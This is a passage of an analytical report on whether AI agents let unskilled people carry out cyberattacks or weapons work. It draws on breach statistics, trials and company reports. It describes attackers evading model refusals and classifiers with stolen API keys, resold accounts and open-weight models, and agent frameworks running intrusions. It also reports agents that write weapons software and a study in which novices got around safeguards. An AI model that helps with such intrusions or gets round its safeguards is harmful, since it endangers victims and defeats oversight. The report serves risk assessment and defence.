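Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, a widely read annual review of security breaches, includes some results from this research. Those results do not independently confirm the study, because Anthropic supplied Verizon with 11 months of the data.

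### More flaws found, and more flaws used

Researchers and software companies give newly disclosed security flaws an identifier in a public register. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, which tracks these flaws, counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November. Another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the recent entries to people searching for flaws with AI. Many of those people are defenders, so the surge does not by itself show that there are more attackers.

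VulnCheck also estimates that attackers exploit a steady 1.4% of recorded flaws. Because the total is growing rapidly, the number exploited is too. By mid-November, VulnCheck had listed 1,363 flaws as exploited in 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counted 884 with first evidence of exploitation in all of 2025.

Much of the increase seems to be recent. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found 495 exploited flaws in the first half of the year, or about 83 a month. If the company counted the same way afterwards, the rate from July to mid-November was more than 190 a month. That would fit the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC has reported since September.

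Counts from two other organisations also rose. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a shorter list of flaws that it has confirmed attackers use, and KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) tallies the additions to it. Google separately tracks exploited flaws, including "zero-days", which attackers use before the software's maker has released a fix. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives Google's monthly averages.

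| Count | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws listed by VulnCheck | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November |
| Flaws added to CISA's list by 27 November | 224 | 324 |
| Exploited flaws tracked by Google, per month | 10.5 | 18 (January to August) |
| Of those, zero-days per month | 8 | 11 (January to August) |

The share of flaws that attackers exploit is a worse guide than the number exploited. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. That is about a sixth of VulnCheck's share, because the two companies observe different attacks and apply different rules. The share also depends on the total number of recorded flaws, which grows for reasons unrelated to crime. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such statistics, never calculates the share, partly because more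 organisations can now register flaws.

Attackers do not seem especially drawn to flaws found with AI. VulnCheck could confirm exploitation of 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. The Next Web reports that Patrick Garrity, the report's author, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". But his judgement covers January to June, and CyberScoop points out that none of the major AI programs for finding flaws ran for that whole period.

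### Where beginners would show up

Beginners are particularly unlikely to be found among those using zero-days. In 2025, users included spyware companies, Chinese espionage groups and established criminal gangs, according to Security Affairs' *Google GTIG*. SecurityBrief Asia's *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks* (2026) reports that Google recorded 78 zero-days in 2024 and 90 in 2025, which Google described as a stable range.

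The increase in 2026 also depends heavily on August, when Google counted 22 zero-days. If the average of 11 a month includes August, the other seven months averaged a little over nine, which is close to the 2025 rate. August may have been the start of a rise or an unusual month.

Flaws with an available fix account for more of the growth than zero-days do. Subtracting zero-days from Google's monthly totals leaves about 2.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. Greig reports in *Google* (2026) that Google's researchers suggest attackers may be using AI to study security updates and quickly write exploits to use against organisations that have not installed them. The exploit_agent system automates this method. The method used to take expertise, so its spread could mean that less skilled people are now carrying out attacks.

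An AI research agent found a flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. The attackers stole data and installed spying tools and programs that mine cryptocurrency. It is unclear from Google's count whether any of the six groups were new to crime.

A flaw also counts as exploited after a single attack, however many people go on to use it. Beginners are likely to start using a flaw after someone else has shown that it works, and by then it is already on the list. A large increase in unskilled attackers could therefore leave all four rows of the table unchanged.

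### The October exploits that did not work

A burst of activity in October 2026 looked more like the work of beginners. On 21 October, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but that most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

VulnCheck, whose researchers review exploit code published online, had noticed the same thing before October. Peterson (2026) writes in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that they had examined more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August, about 40% ahead of the 2025 pace. Fake AI-written exploits had become common whenever a flaw attracted attention. But the reviewers most often rejected a project because it contained no exploit code, only a polished description or a placeholder.

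The October wave may mean that AI has encouraged many people to try writing exploits without enabling them to check the result. That would support the view that agents mainly help people who already have skill. But one person with an agent could publish dozens of exploits, and people publish exploit code for many reasons, including research and attention. Anyone who plans to use a working exploit for crime also has good reason to keep it private. The wave is therefore weak evidence about how many people attacked anyone, and weaker evidence about how many succeeded.

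Reports of real attacks using the PHP flaws were also uncertain. The security company Palo Alto Networks first linked the flaws to a break-in at a European government agency, where the intruder's commands looked like an agent's. Lakshmanan explains in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) that the company later withdrew the link because it could not confirm how the intruder got in. Another company, CYFIRMA, saw someone scanning 216 vulnerable machines for the flaws and attributed the campaign, with moderate confidence, to an operator linked to North Korea's Lazarus group. If CYFIRMA is right, that operator belonged to an established organisation.

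### Losses and complaints

Official figures on losses measure harm more directly, but they can change independently of the number of crimes. Between 2023 and 2024, losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose by a third, from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion, while the number of complaints fell slightly, from about 880,000 to 860,000.

By contrast, ransomware complaints rose from 2,825 to 3,156, while reported losses fell from about $60 million to about $12 million. These loss figures are especially unreliable because some victims report no amount and the FBI leaves out costs such as lost business and repairs.

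Both years came before the first documented extortion using an agent, so they provide a baseline. Losses rose 33% without agents, so a later rise would not by itself show that agents caused it. Most of the losses also came from fraud, in which the criminal usually persuades the victim to pay and may never break into a computer.

### New attackers or faster ones?

The number of successful attacks is the number of attackers multiplied by the average number of attempts each makes and the share of attempts that succeed. If the total doubles, an increase in any of the three could be the cause. The table gives an invented example.

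| | Attackers | Attempts each | Success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10 | 5% | 500 |
| Twice as many attackers | 2,000 | 10 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Same attackers, twice as fast | 1,000 | 20 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Same attackers, twice as effective | 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 1,000 |

Victims would report the same number of attacks in each of the last three rows, and total losses would be equal if each attack cost the same, but the second row is the only one in which anyone new has become able to attack.

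The skill barrier can also fall without causing a large rise in harm. Suppose 10,000 beginners join the original 1,000 attackers, try ten times each and succeed once in a thousand attempts. They would cause 100 more successful attacks. There would be eleven times as many attackers but only 20% more harm, which could be mistaken for normal variation from year to year.

There is direct evidence that attackers have become faster. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. According to CrowdStrike figures reported by TechInformed, the average time criminals took to move from the first machine they broke into to another fell to 29 minutes in 2025. Experienced groups with better tools or beginners with capable agents could account for both changes, and the figures don't show who was responsible.

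Comparing types of attack might help a little. If many beginners were starting to carry out attacks, attempts would probably grow faster than successes, with many crude attacks on poorly defended targets. The noisy framework-based attacks that the NCSC described fit this pattern, but an experienced criminal who sends an agent after thousands of small targets would produce the same pattern.

### Records that could identify newcomers

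Information about the attackers would do more to answer this question. Police can establish whether a suspect has earlier convictions, has worked or studied in computing, and had help from other criminals. If agents have removed the skill barrier, a growing share of people caught for intrusions should be first offenders with no technical training. If existing attackers have instead become faster, suspects should have similar backgrounds to earlier ones but more victims each.

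If 30% of offenders lacked technical training before AI agents and 50% lack it now, about 95 solved cases from each period would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the change. The comparison would work only if police had not become better at catching beginners in particular. Police probably catch careless people most easily in any period, so the change in the untrained share would be more informative than the share in a single year.

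Arrests also come late. In September 2026, a court sentenced an operator of Ryuk, ransomware that was most active around 2019 and 2020. With similar delays, many people who first used agents for crime in 2026 would not appear in conviction statistics until the 2030s. Records of arrests and seized devices would be available sooner, although some of the people arrested will turn out to be innocent.

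Security companies could report how many of the groups they find each year are new to them. New groups are harder to identify than they used to be, because investigators recognise groups partly by their tools. If an old group's agent writes new software for every attack, investigators may mistake the group for a new one. They may also count a hundred beginners as one group if the beginners all use the same downloaded framework.

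AI companies could publish useful figures much faster than courts could. Anthropic could report how many low- and mid-skilled attackers used its models in live operations in each half of the study, and whether they used chat or an agent. It could start with the 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement. The case that agents bring in new attackers would be much stronger if many of the people behind those accounts had little skill of their own, and if investigators could confirm with the victims that the attackers had moved through real networks.

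## What still stands in an unskilled attacker's way

An unskilled attacker still has to get hold of a capable agent, and the agent has to finish before someone stops it. Either could still require skill. A beginner may not know how to get access to a model that will help with an intrusion, and may set off alarms that an experienced intruder would avoid.

### Refusals, bans, identity checks and restricted release

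Companies that run AI models on their own computers can control how people use the models. They train a model to refuse requests for help with an attack, and they add classifiers, which are separate programs that look for signs of misuse and can block a request. A refusal hinders a beginner more than an expert, who can do the refused step by hand. But penetration testers ask for much the same things as criminals, so strict refusals also get in defenders' way.

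Companies also close accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Google disables accounts used to misuse its Gemini models and uses what it learns to improve its classifiers and models. A ban may come only after a break-in has succeeded, and it achieves little if the same person can open another account. Companies therefore check new users, for example by sending a code to their phone. Stricter checks, such as proof of identity or employment, also help the police identify an attacker. Under restricted release, a company offers its most capable model only to chosen customers.

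Anthropic's experience provides some evidence that these controls work. In the cyber cases it reported in September 2026, Anthropic found misuse of its weaker models but no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The company says safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce the model's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks.

There are other possible explanations. The cases go back to December 2025, about four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so attackers had less time to misuse the stronger models. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects. Attackers may also not have needed stronger models, since weaker ones helped them break into companies and a government agency. In that case, restricting the best models would protect well-defended organisations but do little for the rest.

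Anthropic found one case of illicit distillation involving its strongest models. Distillation means training one model on a stronger model's answers. This can pass some of the stronger model's ability to a model that the original developer doesn't control.

### The trade in stolen access

Programs identify themselves to an AI service with a key, a long password tied to the account that is billed. Someone who steals a key can use the service in the key owner's name, so checks on new users don't stop them. The lone hacktivist in Anthropic's September report used stolen keys. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a key taken from one victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Fidelis Security describes an extortion case, investigated by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, in which the agents also ran on stolen keys.

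Attackers can also buy access. Google describes tools that pool many accounts, which people can use to resell access, and tools that create disposable accounts. Attackers use these tools even though they could download other models for free. They may find the commercial models more capable, or they may lack the computers to run a large model themselves.

A stolen API key doesn't disable the model's refusals, and its owner may notice the charges and cancel it. Beginners who try to buy access are also easy targets for forum scammers who sell fake access to Claude.

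### Attack frameworks anyone can download

Anthropic points out that free attack frameworks such as PentAGI now supply much of the scaffold that attackers once had to build. Another framework, ARTEX, became notorious in autumn 2026, after its developer released it that summer for authorised penetration testing. The user connects a model and describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX's agents turn the goal into commands.

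The FBI warned in a 13 November alert, reproduced in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that ARTEX lets attackers "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Cisco Talos likewise judges, in *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), that such frameworks reduce the skill an attacker needs. They are also cheap to run. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) puts the AI charges for some campaigns at up to $1,500.

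However, the best-documented users of ARTEX were not beginners. One was a group aligned with the Chinese state. Another China-linked group, which the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, directed agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. According to *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026), the records show an operator who knew the field and stepped in at decision points. The FBI's statement about minimal expertise may be a better description of what the software makes possible than of its known users.

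Withdrawing a framework does little to stop its use once copies exist. The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse. Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days later. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers. Modified copies and a commercial version are still available.

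### How far downloadable models trail

A framework still needs a model, but anyone can download an open-weight one. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, points out that when attackers run such a model on their own computers, no provider can notice a pattern of misuse or suspend their account. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, partly because they were cheap and lacked observable guardrails.

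Restricting a model's release therefore helps only until open models catch up. AISI's scores on its 32-step range suggest that open models trail by roughly five to seven months. The downloadable GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps in June 2026, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Kimi K3 averaged 17 in July, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The lag may be longer for writing difficult exploits, since Kimi K3 failed on all 41 browser flaws it was tested on. If the lag stayed the same, a downloadable model that matched the April 2026 version of Mythos Preview on the range would have been due between September and November.

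Some attackers have done without such a model. The ARTEX operators Vehent describes mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which gained no foothold on any internal machine when it ran alone in Yu and colleagues' trial. But the operators' targets included South Korean financial institutions with a kind of flaw that Vehent says testers have reported for twenty years. A modest model can be enough against neglected systems, so restricting the best models mainly protects organisations that have already fixed such flaws.

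### Noise matters less when an attack takes hours

Agents are noisy because they try many things quickly, and each attempt can leave a record on the victim's systems. According to Trent, Vapor Panda's agents ran more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with about 40 for a person at a keyboard. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in an hour. ARTEX also leaves recognisable text in some commands and file names. The FBI called the traffic "forensically noisy" in its November alert.

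But noise helps defenders only if they react in time. The FBI warned that some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes an attack, analysed by Microsoft, in which an intruder used a similar framework called CyberStrikeAI against an internet provider. The intruder was searching subscriber records within seven minutes of the first recovered command and had reached three more servers within 13 minutes. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that in a case Google investigated, agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and did their own troubleshooting.

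An attacker who sets off alarms can still succeed by finishing before defenders stop the intrusion. Suppose the attacker needs *t* more hours after the first alarm, and defenders take *m* hours on average to stop an intrusion. If defenders are equally likely to stop it in any given minute while it continues, the attacker's chance of finishing first is e^(−*t*/*m*). The times in the table are invented.

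| Attacker | Time still needed after the first alarm | Chance of finishing if defenders take 8 hours on average | Chance if they take 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled person without AI | 10 hours | 29% | under 0.1% |
| Beginner with a noisy agent | 3 hours | 69% | 5% |
| Skilled person with a quieter agent | 1 hour | 88% | 37% |

The noisy beginner does better than the skilled person without AI when defenders are slow, but nearly always fails when they are fast. The skilled person with an agent still succeeds against fast defenders more than a third of the time, so stealth becomes a more important skill as defenders get faster. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice dated 5 December, advises organisations to cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and to let staff review the decision afterwards.

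Some attacks are hard to spot even though they involve many requests. Vehent writes that in the South Korean cases no single request looked unusual, and that the traffic came from dozens of addresses in several countries. Defenders could recognise the attack only by combining weak signals, such as one session opening an unusual number of records.

Experienced operators can also make their agents harder to notice. Vapor Panda's operator told the agents to look for machines that lacked CrowdStrike's monitoring software, a step a beginner might not think of. But a framework's developer could build in such instructions, and the NCSC has warned that later frameworks may be stealthier.

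### When both sides have agents

Defenders can use agents too. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on a platform for hacking competitions. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable computers and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other. Each team had one agent for attack and one for defence, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The matches produced 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence.

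| Outcome | Number of attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent gained access | 13 of 46 | 28.3% |
| Defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 of 46 | 54.3% |
| Defending agent patched a flaw and the service stayed fully available | 11 of 46 | 23.9% |
| Defending agent did both and the attacker never got in | 7 of 46 | 15.2% |

Defenders seem to have the advantage only if patching a single flaw counts as success (*p* = 0.02). By either of two stricter standards, the difference between attack and defence was not statistically significant. A company also needs its services to keep running, and in 14 of the 25 cases where a defending agent patched the flaw, the service was not fully available throughout. Defending agents often changed settings that had nothing to do with the flaw.

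Under the stricter standards, though, a defence counted as a failure if the defending agent had patched nothing, even if the attacker failed to get in. In 26 of the 46 cases, the attacker didn't get in but the defender still missed the strictest standard.

The set-up also favoured each side in different ways. Defending agents started with full control of their computers, while attacking agents had only an address. The 15-minute limit left little time for an attack with several stages. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and the agents ran on a model from 2025. The results do not show a clear advantage for attackers, but are too imprecise to rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the attackers' lead over the strictest form of defence runs from about −4 to 30 percentage points.

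### Why basic security stops beginners first

The FBI explained in its December notice that AI-run attacks often combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control. Fixing any one of them can keep the combination from working. The bureau therefore recommends starting with weaknesses on a path to important systems, instead of working down a general list ordered by severity.

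Suppose an agent needs four particular weaknesses, each of which is independently present in 80% of networks. A beginner who depends entirely on the agent needs all four, while a skilled person can find a way round any one that is missing. Better maintenance then reduces the share of networks with each weakness to 50%.

| Attacker | Networks open to attack before | Networks open to attack after |
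|---|---|---|
| Beginner, who needs all four weaknesses | 41% | 6% |
| Skilled person, who needs any three | 82% | 31% |

The beginner loses about 85% of the possible targets and the skilled person about 62%. The FortiGate attacker fits this pattern, having usually given up on well-defended networks and moved on to easier ones. Approval rules can also interrupt an attack. In the extortion case Fidelis Security describes, the agents tried to plant a way back into the victim's systems, but the change needed a second person's approval and never took effect.

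Basic security protects the organisations that have it more than it reduces the number of attackers. If 6% of networks remain open, a beginner who tries 50 unrelated networks still has about a 96% chance of finding an open one. Better agents could also learn to break into networks with no known weakness without human help. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did something similar when they found previously unknown flaws. The beginner in the table would then have nearly as many targets as the skilled person.

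### What would show that these barriers hold or fail

If restrictions on access work, AI companies should continue to find no attacks run on their strongest models, and attackers using weaker models should fail against targets that the stronger ones can break into. The restrictions would be failing if attackers regularly used stolen keys to the strongest models, or if downloadable models caught up with those models. Companies could publish how long stolen keys work before someone cancels them. One key worked for the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates for three weeks, long enough for an agent to run more than 160 three-hour intrusions one after another.

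The share of agent-run intrusions that defenders stop before the attacker reaches the goal is a much more useful measure of detection than the number of alarms. The missing trial comparing novices and experts on a defended network could also record whom the defenders stop. If they stopped most of the novices but few of the experts, staying undetected would still require skill from the attacker. If they stopped both groups equally often, any skill at avoiding detection would come from the agent or its framework.

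Insurers or national agencies could test the value of basic security by comparing organisations that install updates promptly with similar ones that don't. Those that update promptly should suffer fewer agent-run break-ins, and those should mostly be the work of skilled attackers. If investigators instead kept finding beginners in promptly updated networks, basic security would no longer be enough to keep them out.

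## Does the same hold for biological and other physical harm?

An agent can carry out every step of an intrusion because the target, the tools and the results are all on computers. Making most weapons also takes manual work, materials and a workshop. If a batch of cells dies or a part cracks, somebody has to notice and tell the agent, so during physical work an agent is little more than a chat assistant. This limit gives more protection the harder the physical work is for a beginner with good advice, and specialists disagree about how hard it is.

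### Tacit knowledge in weapons programmes

The best-known argument that weapons depend on practical know-how concerns nuclear bombs. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that much of what bomb designers know is held by people rather than recorded in words, equations or diagrams. If design work stopped and nobody trained successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them. Writing in The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

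The argument is weaker for design than for construction. Nautilus describes an American experiment in which three young physicists with no weapons background had to design a bomb using only unclassified information. They produced a design but did not have to build anything.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley extended the argument to biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014), drew on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists and concluded that such programmes are slow, expensive and usually disappointing. The book also covers Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, according to a review by Adalja (2015), *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*

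Her later essay, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, gives a Soviet example. One institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce it. The factory's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions then took three more years.

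She argues that some know-how belongs to a team or an organisation, so no single person has all of it. A beginner also cannot tell whether an AI model's advice is right, and even perfect instructions don't give a beginner manual skill. Making a biological agent is only an early stage, and the later ones need different expertise.

Workers at the Soviet factory were trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale. Someone who wanted much less might not need everything the factory lacked. Aum Shinrikyo is a closer parallel to today's terrorists, and it also fell well short of its aims.

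### The argument that the barrier is overstated

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, reply that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Their main historical example is the Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for his 2011 attack without formal expertise. They argue that language models can put into words most of what such a project needs. They report that three models from 2024 gave them accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

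The dialogues are evidence only about the advice, because nobody tested whether a beginner could follow it. The Norwegian case shows that one determined amateur succeeded at a difficult chemical task, but not how many others tried and failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that critics of the skill-barrier argument define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips an expert could write down.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 paper from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak divide laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. By their estimate, learning to reliably follow a whole procedure takes weeks to months, learning to adapt one to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They think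 the simplest route to biological harm requires only the basic skills.

Much of the dispute depends on that last claim. The Soviet factory struggled with adaptation and diagnosis, which Jia and colleagues agree are hard. If a small project can avoid both, the physical work might delay it by only weeks or months. Jia and colleagues point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, so basic competence is common. But those students had teachers to help them, which a lone beginner would not have.

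### A trial with 153 novices

The largest test of AI's help in a real laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Everyone first had a four-hour lesson in using AI, and the models ran without safety classifiers.

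Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. Three of the five tasks formed the core of a process for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio or difference |
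|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 times as likely (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Kept cells growing | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 times as likely (*p* = 0.059) |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 times as likely (*p* = 0.025) |
| Estimated success on a typical task | – | – | 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

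The main result shows no significant benefit, but it is very imprecise. The interval runs from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. The *p*-values in the table come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test would give the third row a *p*-value of about 0.05, on the edge of significance.

Hong and colleagues calculated the 1.42 figure after the trial by combining results from all the tasks. Their model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps in the procedures, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The chatbots seem to have helped people get started and make progress, without clearly helping them finish.

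These results were much worse than test scores had suggested. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In the laboratory, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how a movement should look. Four in ten participants with AI access never uploaded a picture, so the models had to rely on their written descriptions.

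Low completion rates weakened the trial. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group.

The trial was easier than a real project because participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one process. It tested only chat assistance, so Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate what AI with more tools or laboratory automation could do.

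### Bad advice as well as unskilled hands

A reanalysis for SecureBio and RAND suggests that some of the novices failed because the models misled them. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a DNA assembly task in which people had to choose the right materials before doing any manual work. This was the only task at which the AI group succeeded less often than the internet group.

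The success rate at the manual stage may have been as high as 41%, since 12 of the 29 people who used both the right materials and a method that could have worked succeeded. The original analysis implied a rate of only 21% because it counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, and many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, some failures that seemed to come from a lack of tacit knowledge came from a lack of correct information, which better models can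 supply.

### Larger gains on computers

Novices gain much more from AI when the biology tasks are done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, as agents sometimes did in the cyber studies. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

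The 4.16 and 1.42 figures come from different tasks and measures, so comparing them gives only a rough guide. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with laboratory work.

Britain's AISI rates novices' abilities with AI more highly. Its tests found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI also said its internal studies showed that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model. But novices who succeed with AI don't always succeed because of it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more than half of the people without AI managed to keep cells growing.

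Smaller laboratory trials don't settle the question. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic trial with eight people that found no evidence of uplift, and another with ten people that found a trend towards uplift but was too small to be conclusive.

### Agents and newer models

No published laboratory trial appears to have given novices an agent or a model from 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the closest recent study, which asked novices to write a plan with either the company's new Beam model or Kimi K3. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and comparing two models cannot show how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection says laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

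Agents have done well on their own at the computer-based parts of biology. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested eight models as agents on practical tasks, including DNA design and writing instructions for a laboratory robot, and found that they matched or exceeded human experts. This suggests that agents are lowering the skill barrier for the digital part of a biological project, as they are for computer intrusion, but it is little evidence about people who have to do the rest by hand.

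Even if novices' laboratory results improved greatly, the danger might not increase by as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how the risk would change if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement, but it implies that they expected other barriers, or people who already have the skills, to account for much of the risk.

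### Who used Claude for weapons work

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which described the hacktivist and the Changsha students, also covers six conventional weapons cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the four cases that involved developing weapons or their software, the users already had the relevant expertise and access to the hardware.

The Yemen-based group came closest to using a finished weapon. It was developing guided rockets and missiles. It used several copies of Claude Code in place of human software engineers, with one writing code and another reviewing it. The group then test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

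In one of the Russian cases, a small freelance team with ties to a regional university built software for a swarm of attack drones, tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build targeting software, and another user in China had it draft a proposal of more than 200 pages for a naval weapon. In each case the agent or chatbot did work that the user would otherwise have needed programmers or clerks to do. These cases fit the view that agents mainly make skilled people more capable.

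The remaining two cases involved buying goods and gathering intelligence. One user in Russia had agents compare prices and keep purchasing records while Claude drafted letters to suppliers. Agents can therefore do the office work involved in obtaining materials, although the buyer still had to pay and take delivery.

The five biological cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The company judged that one researcher received mainly clerical help, because its safeguards confined the dangerous parts of the work to its weakest models. At the other extreme, a stronger model drafted a complete grant application, including the hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. None of the cases shows a beginner acquiring laboratory skill.

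This is only weak evidence that beginners aren't trying. Anthropic designed its biological classifiers mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, so they may have blocked novices before they did anything worth reporting. Anthropic also reported only the most notable cases, as it did for cyber.

### Which parts an agent can take over

| Part of a physical project | What an agent can do itself | What a person still has to do |
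|---|---|---|
| Research and design | Search the literature, run calculations and draft a plan | Judge whether the plan suits the equipment available |
| Software | Write it, test it in simulation and correct it | Connect it to real hardware and run physical tests |
| Buying | Compare products, write to suppliers and keep records | Pay, and receive the goods |
| Manual work | Only advise | Handle materials correctly and safely |
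| Finding faults | Analyse measurements and pictures that someone supplies | Notice the problem, record it and repeat the work |

Remote-controlled laboratories could let agents do some of the manual work. But in the Shanghai example described in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026), people still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures.

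As in the ten-step intrusion example, the chances of success at each step multiply, but here an agent improves only some of them. The table uses invented success rates for a project with five steps done on a computer and three done by hand.

| Person | Each computer step | Each manual step | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner alone | 50% | 20% | 0.03% |
| Beginner with an agent | 95% | 20% | 0.6% |
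| Beginner with an agent, after practice | 95% | 60% | 17% |
| Skilled person alone | 80% | 90% | 24% |
| Skilled person with an agent | 95% | 90% | 56% |

The agent makes the beginner about 25 times as likely to succeed, but the beginner still nearly always fails. The skilled person's chance of success rises by 32 percentage points, because they can already do the manual work. Practice improves the beginner's chances far more than the agent alone does, so it matters a lot whether the necessary skills take weeks to learn, as Jia and colleagues believe, or years.

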